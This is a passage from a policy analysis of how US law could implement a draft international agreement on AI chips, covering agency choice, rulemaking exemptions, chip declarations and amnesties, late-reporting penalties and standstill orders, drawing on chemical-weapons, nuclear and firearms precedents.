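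The Act identifies the treaty by the date it opened for signature, in 1993, and does not add "as amended", so a company could argue that Congress meant only the original schedules. A chip statute should specify which version of the treaty it refers to.

Broad wording caused more trouble in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the car and front door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, giving her a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The words of the 1998 Act seemed to fit, since the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. All nine justices sided with Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to reach a purely local crime, which state law normally handles. The other three thought that the Act plainly covered her conduct but that Congress lacked the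 constitutional power to go that far.

The draft agreement's definition of an AI chip could lead to a similar case. It includes graphics processors, and possibly hardware designed for other purposes that owners could adapt for AI. A gaming café with 60 computers, each with a 24 GB graphics card, would exceed the limit because it has 1,440 GB of memory in one building. A judge would want to avoid penalizing the café, and might hold that the statute covers only equipment meant for AI. The 64-chip firm could then argue that it had bought its servers for scientific simulation.

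Congress's power over interstate commerce would give the government a stronger position than it had in *Bond*, and precise wording would strengthen it further. The statute should state that it applies to every cluster above the limit, whatever the owner uses it for, and should require the authority to publish the speed and memory of each common chip model. It should also exclude personal computers by name. The treaty's annex would need the same exclusion, or the statute would cover less than the United States had promised to cover. The exclusion should end once computers work together on a single AI task, so that people cannot use rooms full of gaming computers to train models.

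## Choosing the agency and issuing rules quickly

A chip statute would leave many decisions to the national authority, such as when to lower the cluster limit and which chips to release from control. Congress therefore has to choose an agency and decide how much that agency must consult the public before its rules bind a firm with 64 chips.

### How the chemical and nuclear programmes divide the work

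Under the 1998 Act, the State Department is the national authority, but it mainly deals with the treaty organisation and other governments. It works with an interagency group that includes the secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy and the Attorney General. The President decides by executive order which agencies write the regulations. Commerce received most of the work on industry, so an ordinary chemical company reports to the same bureau that licenses exports.

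The Additional Protocol programme divides sites among agencies mainly by who already supervises them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles the sites it licenses, such as civilian reactors. The Energy Department handles its own laboratories, and the Commerce Department covers most of the remaining companies, such as manufacturers of specialised nuclear equipment.

No federal agency licenses data centres, so the same approach would make Commerce the regulator of nearly all the private ones. If an Energy contractor rented space in the same building as the 64-chip firm, two regulators might each count half of what the treaty treats as one cluster. The statute should therefore give each building a single regulator.

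The law should also name the agencies, because waiting for an executive order to assign the work took eight months under the 1998 Act and more than 13 under the 2006 Act. The President could still later reassign the work if Congress chose badly.

### Which agency suits chips

| | Commerce's export-control bureau | Energy Department | New commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of chips | Writes the performance limits in chip export rules | Buys and runs supercomputers | None until it hires |
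| Inspectors | Staff who accompany foreign inspectors at chemical plants | Nuclear safeguards specialists | None until it hires |
| Secure sites | None | Guarded laboratories and weapons plants | None |
| Conflict of mission | Belongs to a department that promotes American business | Owns large clusters that the treaty would cover | Little |
| Presidential control | The President can dismiss its head at will | Same | Probably the same since June 2026 |

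Commerce has a conflict of interest because it acquired about a tenth of Intel, a chip maker, in 2025. That stake gives a regulator within the department a reason to go easy on the industry. Energy would also have a conflict, because it would have to enforce the treaty against its own laboratories.

Congress faced a similar conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety. A 1974 law abolished the commission and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened 100 days after President Ford signed it. That pace would be quick enough even for the draft agreement, but the NRC inherited trained staff and a working set of rules. A chip commission would have neither unless Congress transferred people from Commerce and Energy, which would then lose them when they were most needed.

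The best division of work is probably for Commerce to write the rules and take declarations while Energy stores relocated chips at sites it already guards. State would deal with the treaty organisation, as it does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress could reduce Commerce's conflict of interest by barring officials who promote chip sales or manage the government's Intel stake from taking part in decisions under the statute.

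### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress might want to protect the head of a chip authority from dismissal, so that a president could not pressure them to spare a favoured company or punish a critic. The Supreme Court made this much harder in June 2026 with *Trump v. Slaughter*. Donald Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let him remove commissioners only for specified causes. Six of the nine justices held that restriction unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissions.

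The majority's reasoning would almost certainly apply to a chip commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court's view is that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Ordering the 64-chip firm to move its servers would fit that description. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", but a new commission would have no such tradition.

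Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They are a poor fit for a chip treaty because a few vacant seats could stop the government from issuing any orders during the 120 days.

Giving the authority less discretion would be safer. The statute could require it to treat similar clusters alike and to publish its reasons whenever it released a chip from control, so that a rival could see if the 64-chip firm had received a favour. The Court also left open whether the President may directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency. A chief inspector appointed by the Commerce Secretary might therefore keep some protection from dismissal, but the programme should not depend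 on it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders named in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of them runs the Commerce or Energy Department, though the force might seem a natural home for a chip programme.

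Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The draft agreement allows the same amount of time to register and consolidate every covered cluster in the country. The Force will also consider how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the Force's job as coordination, unlike that of a conventional regulator.

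With Commerce and Energy added, the Force could do the work of the interagency group in the 1998 Act. It could not make binding rules for chip owners, because the President cannot give a task force powers that Congress has not granted. Congress would have good reasons not to grant them. Trump has told the Force to keep America in the lead in a race that the draft agreement would stop, and companies might hesitate to give their trade secrets to a body run by the head of the intelligence agencies.

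### How an agency makes a rule

Most federal rules go through notice and comment, a procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception* (Migala, 2024) notes that this can take a few months or several years. Other laws and a presidential order have added steps.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| The agency drafts a proposal and estimates its costs | Weeks to many months |
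| The White House budget office reviews the proposal if it is significant | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| The agency publishes the proposal and the public comments on it | 30 to 60 days |
| The agency revises the rule and answers the important comments | Often several months |
| The budget office reviews the final version | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| The published rule waits before taking effect | At least 30 days, or 60 for a rule with major economic effects |

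The comment period is often a small part of the time it takes to issue a rule. In May 2018 the State Department proposed to stop controlling exports of certain firearms and allowed 45 days for comments. The final rule appeared 20 months after the proposal.

Even a rushed chip rule, with 30 days each for comments, revision and the wait before it takes effect, would take 90 of the 120 days, not counting any White House review. That would leave one month for owners to file and for the government to compile the national register.

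The forms need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency that wants the same information from ten or more people must normally publish two notices, allow 90 days in total for comment, and obtain clearance from the budget office. Without clearance, the government generally cannot penalise anyone for ignoring the form. The Act has an emergency procedure, but a chip statute should exempt the first declaration rather than rely on it.

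### The foreign-affairs exemption

The APA's procedure does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency that can rely on this exemption may issue a binding rule immediately. Migala found that agencies have used the exemption more often and that litigants have therefore challenged it more often. A chip rule that carries out a treaty seems a strong candidate for the exemption, but courts have disagreed about how close the connection to foreign affairs must be.

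In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the government won. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it had required men from certain countries, most of them largely Muslim, to register with immigration officials. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, found that public rulemaking would have had "definitely undesirable international consequences". It reasoned that a public debate over why some countries' citizens were dangerous might have revealed intelligence and offended those countries, and that the delay would have weakened defences against another attack.

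The government lost in *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018), which concerned a rule denying asylum to people who crossed the Mexican border outside official entry points. Government lawyers said the rule would help in negotiations with Mexico. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, said the government must explain how public comment would cause harm unless the harm is obvious, and that it had not shown why the talks required an immediate rule.

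In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition et al v. Trump et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside another asylum rule, which affected people who had travelled through a third country. The court asked whether the rule "clearly and directly" involved foreign affairs, and found that a possible benefit to later negotiations was too indirect. The rule had been in force for almost a year when the court set it aside.

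*International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Pena* (1994) is a better precedent for a chip rule. The D.C. Circuit accepted the exemption because the rule implemented an international agreement, according to the case summary in Midpage's *E.B. v. U.S. Department of State* (2022). That agreement was with Mexico, on commercial drivers' licences. A chip rule that only repeated Article V's requirement of 14 days' notice before a transfer would be in a similar position.

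Most of the rules would go further than the treaty. If Commerce required the 64-chip firm to install a particular tracking device that the treaty did not mention, the firm could argue that this was a US decision about a building in the US. In *E.B. v. Department of State* (2022), the US District Court in Washington considered a rule requiring people to obtain a passport before entering an annual lottery for US visas. Squire Patton Boggs' *Trump Administration Issues Potentially Sweeping Guidance on Trade, Immigration Rulemakings* reports that the court refused the exemption even though the rule applied only to foreigners.

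The executive branch has tried to widen the exemption. In a notice published on March 14, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) determined that it covers all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across U.S. borders. Jacobs (2025), in *Rubio Declares Most Immigration Actions Exempt from Federal Notice-and-Comment Requirements*, expected agencies to apply the exemption to most changes in immigration rules. An article in Lawfare called Rubio's interpretation of "foreign affairs" "extraordinarily broad".

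Trade lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide the question for themselves. They are probably right, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Even if judges accepted the determination in full, it would cover chips that cross a border but not servers that stay in a US data center.

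Courts have continued to apply narrow tests since the notice. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued a rule that would have let an appeals board dismiss most immigration appeals without considering them. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, Judge Randolph Moss held that the rule did not "clearly and directly" involve the conduct of international relations (Ligon 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bid to Toss Immigrant Appeals Blocked by Federal Judge* (2026) reports that he vacated the rule's main provisions 30 days after publication, hours before they were due to take effect.

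In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin struck down a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. He held that the fee was an unlawful tax and that the government should have allowed public comment, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). The government had not shown that a comment period would harm foreign relations. Another federal court had earlier upheld the fee, and the government appealed within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Is Appealing Ruling on $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports. A chip programme that relied on the foreign affairs exemption could face the same uncertainty for longer than its 120 days.

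### The good-cause exemption

An agency may also skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that the procedure is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publishes its reasons with the rule. Judge Sorokin rejected this defence as well, partly because the government had not published its reasons.

Real emergencies can qualify. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed an immediate rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination for staff at health facilities that receive federal funds. The government had explained that it needed the rule in place before winter, when infections were likely to rise.

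The emergency argument for skipping public comment depends on the size of the cluster. Leaving 10,000 H100s unmonitored during a month of comment would be dangerous, since they could finish a forbidden training run in little more than a day. A firm with 64 chips would need months, and a judge might well ask why the government could not take 30 days to hear its comments. Commerce should therefore issue separate rules for large and small clusters, so that a court that rejects the emergency argument for small owners does not also strike down the rule for large data centres.

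The government could also argue that advance notice would prompt owners to split up or hide their clusters. In both asylum cases, it similarly argued that notice would cause a rush to the border, but the judges wanted better evidence. In the 2020 case, the government had offered little more than a newspaper article. Sales and location records would be stronger evidence if they showed that chips moved after earlier announcements.

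Commerce would have a harder time proving good cause if Congress passed the statute well before the treaty took effect, as it did for the Additional Protocol. The agency would have had plenty of time to take comments, and courts rarely accept an emergency as good cause when the agency created it by waiting.

### Writing an exemption into the statute

Congress can avoid most of these arguments with an express exemption. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's work under the Act from the APA's rulemaking procedure and its provisions for judicial review. Commerce could not rely on this exemption for chip rules, because the Act deals mainly with exports and a chip statute would regulate possession within the United States.

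Courts tested the exemption after State and Commerce issued linked rules in January 2020 that moved computer files for 3D-printed guns from State's list of controlled weapons to Commerce's less strict export rules. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and in March a trial judge blocked the part of State's rule covering the files. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision 2–1 and ordered the judge to dismiss the case. The majority held that Congress had barred APA lawsuits against both rules.

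The government won, but it took almost 14 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a notice of the result in June 2021. Much of the dispute was about the word "designation" in the statute behind State's rule. The statute barred courts from reviewing the "designation" of weapons, and the trial judge thought this did not cover taking an item off the list. A chip statute should specify that its exemption covers decisions to add, change and remove controls.

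Congress should copy only the part of the exemption that ends the duty to consult in advance, which would save most of the time, and should still let owners sue over the content of a rule. The Ninth Circuit required "clear and convincing" evidence before it would accept that Congress had barred lawsuits, and a judge would be especially reluctant to find such a bar in a law that took away people's property. Congress could still choose the court and the deadline.

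### What public comment is worth

An agency can also learn from comments, as Commerce did with the firearms rules. It was exempt from the comment procedure but asked for comments anyway. Commerce first proposed no special control for gun files, although its ordinary rules did not cover files posted online. After many people objected to the transfer, it added a control for those files.

Chip owners would probably find similar mistakes, such as a definition that covers gaming cafés. Commerce would do better to learn of them before it issues orders than from a judge afterwards.

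Consultation also makes a rule fairer to people who had no part in the treaty negotiations. Judge Moss, quoted by Townhall (2026), wrote that issues so fundamental to people's rights should be addressed "before—rather than after—a rule takes effect". The 64-chip firm may still dislike the rule, but it will have had a chance to propose a cheaper alternative, such as monitoring in its existing hall.

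Taking public comments can help or hurt an agency in court. Courts can set aside a rule if the agency failed to consider an important problem, and a record of comments and answers helps show that it did consider it. Judge Sorokin struck down the visa fee partly because the government's record contained almost no explanation for it. But comments also raise more points that an agency might fail to address. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency had probably not adequately answered one concern that commenters had raised.

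### Binding rules first, comments afterwards

An interim final rule is a compromise that binds people immediately and lets them comment afterwards. Calling a rule "interim final" does not protect it legally, and the rule that Judge Moss vacated was an interim final rule. To delay comments this way, the agency needs either one of the APA's exemptions or permission from Congress.

Congress gave such permission in 1996, when it told the Federal Aviation Administration to charge aircraft that cross American airspace without landing. The law instructed the agency to publish its first fees as an interim final rule and then seek comments. In *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit agreed that this instruction replaced the ordinary procedure. The court still vacated the fees, because the agency had not tied them to its costs as the law required.

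A later round of comments can make the final rule more secure. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules on exemptions from insurance coverage for contraception. They had begun as interim rules, and the Court held that the request for comments in those interim rules had given the public enough notice. A clause for chips could read:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall publish the first regulations under this Act as interim final rules within 60 days of enactment. Section 553 of title 5 and chapter 35 of title 44, United States Code, do not apply to these interim rules, which may take effect on publication despite section 801 of title 5. The Secretary shall then accept public comments for at least 60 days and publish final rules, with answers to significant comments, within one year of enactment.

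The three references remove the comment procedure, the approval of forms and the 60-day wait for major rules. Congress has to name them because, under the APA, a later law changes the APA's procedures only if it does so expressly.

Agencies sometimes leave interim rules in place for years, and the one-year deadline might not prevent this. Congress could make the interim rules expire at the deadline, but if Commerce were late, every owner would be free of them and the United States would be in breach of the treaty. Letting owners ask a court to order Commerce to finish the final rules would be better.

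If Congress passes the statute well before the treaty takes effect, Commerce should use the ordinary procedure for the main rules and take the time to get them right. The exemption would then be useful mainly when the treaty organisation makes a sudden change, such as lowering the cluster limit.

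## Declarations, amnesties and late reporting

The 64-chip firm's first duty under a chip statute would be to report its chips, because the national authority cannot inspect, freeze or move chips it does not know about. Drafters can use the 1998 Act as a model for that duty when an owner has nothing to hide, but it is much less useful for an owner who misses the deadline and then fears that reporting late will lead to prosecution.

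### What an owner reports

Title IV of the 1998 Act requires anyone who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a listed chemical to keep records and file reports. The government may demand only "the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for the treaty organisation's work, and agencies must try not to ask for anything a company already reports under another law.

The 64-chip firm would have to supply one address, one chip model, 64 serial numbers and a description of the links between eight servers for the draft agreement's register. The national authority would need more information to check the declaration, including the names of the firm's landlord, lender and supplier. The form should therefore have two parts, one that goes to the treaty organisation and one that stays in the United States.

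Owners should file their declarations by day 30, which leaves the authority 90 days to check them before the national register is due. Owners should then confirm or correct their entries every 60 days, so that the authority has a month to compile each 90-day update.

The 1998 Act exempts certain by-products in waste and mixtures containing less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The equivalent for chips is the exemption for clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, but it should apply only to owners. Sellers need a lower limit, because a buyer could get 16 chips from each of three distributors. Scher and colleagues expect governments to monitor sales above a single H100-equivalent.

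### Checking declarations against each other

Scher and colleagues would compare declarations with several years of sales records, which they consider less reliable for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer. Reports from other businesses that deal with a chip owner would help.

| Who reports | What they report | What the report can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The register details, plus the names of its host, lender and seller | A host, lender or seller that has not reported |
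| Data-centre host | Each customer's servers and power use | A customer that runs more servers than it declared |
| Lender | Serial numbers of chips pledged as security | Chips that the borrower left out |
| Seller | Buyer, delivery address and serial numbers | A buyer that never declared |

If the firm declared only seven of its eight servers, the seller's invoice and the loan documents would both list eight more chips than the declaration. The host's meter would also show about 5.6 kilowatts of extra power use, since each H100 in the undeclared server draws about 700 watts. Scher and colleagues consider power monitoring useful only for sites with around 10,000 chips or more, but a host that bills each tenant for electricity can notice much smaller loads.

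A mismatch between a register and an owner's stock does not prove that the owner lied, because the register may be wrong. For *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General surveyed 299 inspectors who compare the federal register of machine guns, silencers and similar weapons with dealers' stock. About 46 percent found a discrepancy always or most of the time, and 44 percent said that the register was at fault always or most of the time. Only 2 percent usually blamed the dealer.

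In the weapons register, correcting one entry on a form that listed several weapons changed every entry on the form. This software fault would be especially harmful in a chip register. The 64-chip firm would list 64 serial numbers on one form, so replacing one failed chip could corrupt the other 63 entries. The inspector general found no case in which an error had led to a wrongful prosecution or seizure, but a chip statute should still give owners time, perhaps 14 days, to explain a mismatch before the authority can fine them.

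### Keeping declarations confidential

Companies would worry about who could read their declarations. The 1998 Act exempts confidential business information from public records requests, and officials who leak it face up to five years in prison. Before publishing such information in the national interest, the government must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing.

However, the Act lets the government pass the information to the treaty organisation and other member states. Under the draft agreement, the technical body would have to give everything it received to both the United States and China. Each country would therefore learn the addresses and network layouts of all the other's declared clusters.

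For leaks abroad, the 1998 Act provides for visa bans and economic sanctions, and some of the sanctions last at least ten years. They would be a poor remedy against China, because the treaty depends on China's cooperation and sanctioning it could do more damage than the leak. Sending less information would be safer, which is another reason to keep the names of lenders and suppliers in the domestic part of the form.

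Drafters should not copy the clause that lets agencies use companies' reports to enforce the 1998 Act "or any other law". The clause did little harm in a programme for lawful chemical plants, but it could make the duty to report unenforceable against an individual who has held chips illegally.

### When a declaration is a confession

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. An owner who declares on time usually admits no crime, because owning the chips is lawful. A late declaration is evidence of an offence, and it may also reveal that the owner smuggled the chips or illegally split up a cluster.

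The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). Federal law required people to register certain weapons, including machine guns and sawn-off shotguns. Those who had made or acquired a weapon lawfully did not have to register it again, so the duty fell mainly on people who had already broken the law. They had to tell the government who they were, where they kept the weapon and whether they had a felony conviction.

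The Court held that a person who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination had a complete defence to charges of failing to register a weapon or possessing an unregistered one. It did not strike down the registration requirement, since a few innocent people, such as someone who found a lost gun, also had to register. The government asked the Court to let the prosecution stand by limiting how officials could use the information, but the Court declined.

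Congress rewrote the law later that year to make the person transferring a weapon responsible for registering it to the new owner. It also barred prosecutors from using registration information, directly or indirectly, against the person who supplied it over an offence committed before or at the time they supplied it.

In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades, the Supreme Court upheld the new registration system. The defendants argued that registering might incriminate them later. The Court replied that the Fifth Amendment does not protect "a career of crime about to be launched", according to the opinion on FindLaw. It also held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, because hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not an innocent act. People have less reason to suspect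 that owning a rack of servers is unlawful, so a chip statute should require proof that the owner knew of the duty to declare.

*Freed* left open how much protection Congress must offer. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may compel testimony if it uses neither the testimony nor any evidence derived from it. Prosecutors must then prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Sellers should therefore have to report before owners do, so that the authority already has the invoices when a late declaration arrives.

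The 64-chip firm could not use the privilege against self-incrimination to refuse to declare, because only individuals have that privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court required a man to hand over the records of companies he owned and ran, even though the records might incriminate him. If signing the declaration would incriminate the firm's director, the firm would have to appoint somebody else to sign. But a researcher who owned 24 chips in her own name could refuse. Immunity for declaring late would not be enough to compel her if her declaration also revealed smuggling.

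### What gun amnesties achieved

Gun programmes are the best available evidence on how many owners come forward when a government offers them a safe period.

| Programme | Rules | Firearms registered or surrendered | What is known about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1968 | 30 days to register, without payment or prosecution | About 65,000 | No reliable estimate |
| Australia, 1996–97 | About a year to surrender newly banned guns for payment | About 640,000 | In 2016 officials estimated that there were more than 260,000 illegal firearms of all kinds |
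| New Zealand, 2019 | About five months to surrender newly banned guns for payment | About 60,000 | Earlier estimates of the banned stock ranged from under 60,000 to over 150,000 |
| Canada, since 2020 | A ban, repeated amnesties, then payment for businesses before individuals | About 12,000 from businesses by spring 2025 | Estimates of the banned stock ranged from 150,000 to over 500,000 |

Nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate from these figures. New Zealand had registered few of the guns it banned, so its 60,000 could be nearly all of them or fewer than half. Even the American count is uncertain. Larson reported in the trade magazine Small Arms Review in 2000 that it later fell to about 57,200, partly because officials had stopped treating some of the weapons as restricted. A chip authority with several years of sales records would at least know roughly how many chips to look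 for.

Canada's programme to collect banned guns shows the danger of repeatedly extending deadlines. The government banned about 1,500 models in May 2020 and set an amnesty to expire in 2022. It then extended the deadline to 2023, to 2025 and to October 2026, so owners had good reason to expect another extension. Officials expected a 2025 trial in Cape Breton to collect about 200 guns, but it collected 25. The national declaration period for individuals did not open until January 2026.

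The United States stopped letting owners register existing unregistered weapons when an amnesty ended on December 1, 1968. Before 1968, officials could accept a late registration if they decided that the owner had not broken the law wilfully, as Larson describes. The Office of the Inspector General explains that unregistered weapons are now contraband, which owners must surrender or forfeit, so someone who inherits an unregistered machine gun cannot legalise it. The same rule would be self-defeating for chips, because the authority wants hidden clusters registered however late their owners come forward.

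Chips should be easier to find than guns. They have fewer owners and sellers, they need a lot of power, and they become outdated within a few years, while a gun can still work after decades in storage.

### What lateness should cost

A fixed amnesty is simple to advertise, but it gives owners no reason to come forward once it ends. A penalty that rises with delay continues to give them one. In this example, the 64-chip firm saves $500 a day by staying hidden, because it avoids moving its servers and paying for an empty hall. The first schedule below uses the 1998 Act's maximum civil fine of $5,000 for each missed report, with reports due every 60 days. The second charges $10 per chip per day if the firm comes forward and $50 if the authority finds the chips first.

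| What happens | Saved by delay | Result under flat fines | Result under daily charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm declares 30 days late | $15,000 | Gains $10,000 | Loses $4,200 |
| The firm declares 180 days late | $90,000 | Gains $75,000 | Loses $25,200 |
| The authority finds the chips after 180 days | $90,000 | Gains $75,000 | Loses $486,000 |

Under flat fines, the firm makes money by hiding its chips even if the authority is certain to find them. Under the 1998 Act, anyone who knowingly fails to report also faces up to a year in prison, which might persuade a manager to file when the fine would not.

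Daily charges solve this problem but create another. After 180 days, the firm would owe $115,200 if it came forward, so it might be tempted to stay hidden. Hiding for another 180 days would save it $90,000 more but expose it to a charge of $1,152,000 if discovered. The firm would be better off financially declaring only if it put the chance of discovery during those further 180 days above about 18 percent. Capping the charge for voluntary declarations at $50,000 would lower that threshold to about 12 percent. However, the firm would reach the cap after 78 days, and from then on only the risk of discovery would discourage further delay. Congress should probably accept that drawback, because a firm that has hidden its chips for months needs an affordable way to come forward.

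Article X of the draft agreement already protects people who report concealed chips and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would keep them silent. Congress could make discovery more likely by paying them as well. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. If the reward were a tenth of the firm's charge, a technician who reported after 180 days would receive $57,600, but one who waited another 180 days would receive twice as much. A fixed reward per chip would remove this incentive to wait.

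A clause that combined these features could read:

> An owner who declares late but before the national authority notifies the owner of an investigation shall pay $10 per chip for each day of delay, up to $50,000. The authority may not waive this charge unless the owner could not reasonably have known of the duty. No federal or state prosecutor may use the information that an individual declares under this Act, or evidence derived from it, against that individual in a criminal case about conduct before or at the time of the declaration. This protection does not cover false declarations.

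### The expectation of a second amnesty

Owners who expect another amnesty may wait for it, and those who declared on time may feel cheated if it comes. Canada's extensions suggest that this risk is real. Australia also held a second national amnesty in 2017 and began a permanent one in 2021. People who had waited could use these to avoid prosecution, but the government generally no longer paid them.

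In the United States, the 1968 law lets the government announce any number of further amnesties of up to 90 days each. By 2000, according to Larson, it had not held another under that power. Shea, in the same magazine, was still calling for another some 40 years after the first. An owner who held out in 1968 for better terms would have lost out by waiting.

The clause above reduces the reward for waiting because owners can always declare late, but on worse terms than if they had declared on time. A free amnesty would still be fair for owners who previously had no duty to declare, for instance if the treaty's limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. American officials did something similar in 1994, when they reclassified certain shotguns and let owners register them.

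No clause can stop a later Congress from granting a general amnesty. But a firm that waited for one would have to keep its chips hidden from its landlord, lender and technicians while the chips lost value.

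## Freezing declared chips before they are moved

Once the 64-chip firm has declared its chips, the national authority knows where they are but may not be able to move them for months. If owners declare by day 30 and the state must finish consolidation by day 120, the wait could last 90 days. On the drafters' slower schedule for small clusters, it would last at least 11 months. During the wait, a standstill order freezes the sale, movement and some uses of declared chips.

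### What can go wrong while the chips wait

A firm that expects to lose control of its chips has a reason to sell them while buyers will still pay full price. It could also split up the cluster or ship it abroad, since eight servers would fit in a large van.

The chips can also be dangerous even if they are never moved. The draft agreement bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for new models. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, 64 H100s would reach 10²³ operations in about 18 days. The firm could download a published model and complete nearly five runs of that size in 90 days. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete one run in less than three hours. Exceeding the limit would be illegal anyway, but probably nobody would notice before monitoring began.

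Article V's 14-day notice rule covers only movement, and it binds states. A standstill order would extend the rule to owners. If the firm found a buyer on day 31, it could not deliver the servers before day 45, or at all if the treaty's technical body refused approval.

The 1998 Act has no equivalent freeze. Its text, reproduced in *General Provisions*, lets the government ask a district court to stop reporting and inspection violations, or to compel any action that the Act or the treaty requires. A judge can also freeze property without notice, but only for forfeiture linked to chemical weapons crimes. Suing thousands of chip owners who have broken no rule would take too long, so the chip statute should impose the main freeze itself.

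### What the order should forbid

| Restriction | What it prevents | Effect on the 64-chip firm |
|---|---|---|
| No sale, export or move without approval | Dispersal | Small, unless it planned to sell or its lease is ending |
| No fast links between servers | Large training runs | Each eight-chip server can still run existing models |
| No training above 10²² operations | Training that the treaty would monitor | It loses customers who need more than about two days on all 64 chips |
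| Power off | All use | It loses all income from the chips |

The first three restrictions could apply to every covered cluster until monitoring begins. Powering off should require a separate order, because Article VII's power-off rule applies to chips whose use nobody can verify, and before inspectors arrive that could include almost every cluster in the country.

Article VII also gives the technical body the milder options of limiting the speed of chips and of the links between them. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links than running a finished model. If the firm unplugged the cables between its eight servers, each server alone would need about 146 days to reach 10²³ operations, longer than the 90-day wait. Methods for training over slow links could weaken this safeguard, which is one reason the draft agreement restricts research on such methods.

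The order also has to allow repairs. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 fail at about 9 percent a year, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026), so the firm would lose about six chips a year. Technicians should be able to replace them, but the firm must keep the broken chips on site because they still count as working under the treaty. In a fire or flood, the firm should be able to move its servers immediately and report the move afterwards, as Article V allows.

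Essential services are harder to protect because the draft agreement doesn't exempt them from the power-off rule, though it lets the technical body exempt medical technology and some other uses from the training limits. If a hospital depends on the firm's servers, the authority should transfer the hospital's work to a monitored data centre before switching them off.

To check compliance, officials could seal the racks and network ports, require dated photographs of serial numbers, and collect the host's power readings. The 64 chips draw about 45 kilowatts at full load, so a meter would show whether they were running. The meter would not reliably distinguish training from other work, so the seals on the network ports are also important.

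A clause could read:

> From the day the Agreement enters into force, a person must have the national authority's written approval to sell, export or move a covered chip, to connect it to chips in another server by a link faster than the authority allows, or to use it in a training run above 10²² operations. Once monitoring of the chip begins, only transfers still require approval. The authority may order an owner to power off covered chips only if the Coalition Technical Body finds in writing that milder measures cannot verify their use. The order lapses after 30 days unless the authority has offered the owner and any secured lender a hearing, and after 90 days unless the authority renews it with reasons. The authority shall decide any request for an exception within 5 days. An owner may move chips without approval to protect life or prevent serious damage, and shall report the move within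 24 hours.

If the authority missed the hearing deadline, the firm could switch its chips back on but still could not sell them. The lapse might put the United States in breach of the treaty, so officials would have a strong reason to hold the hearing on time.

### When the state may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving people of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to object. The general freeze probably does not require individual hearings. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings on a decision that affected them all alike.

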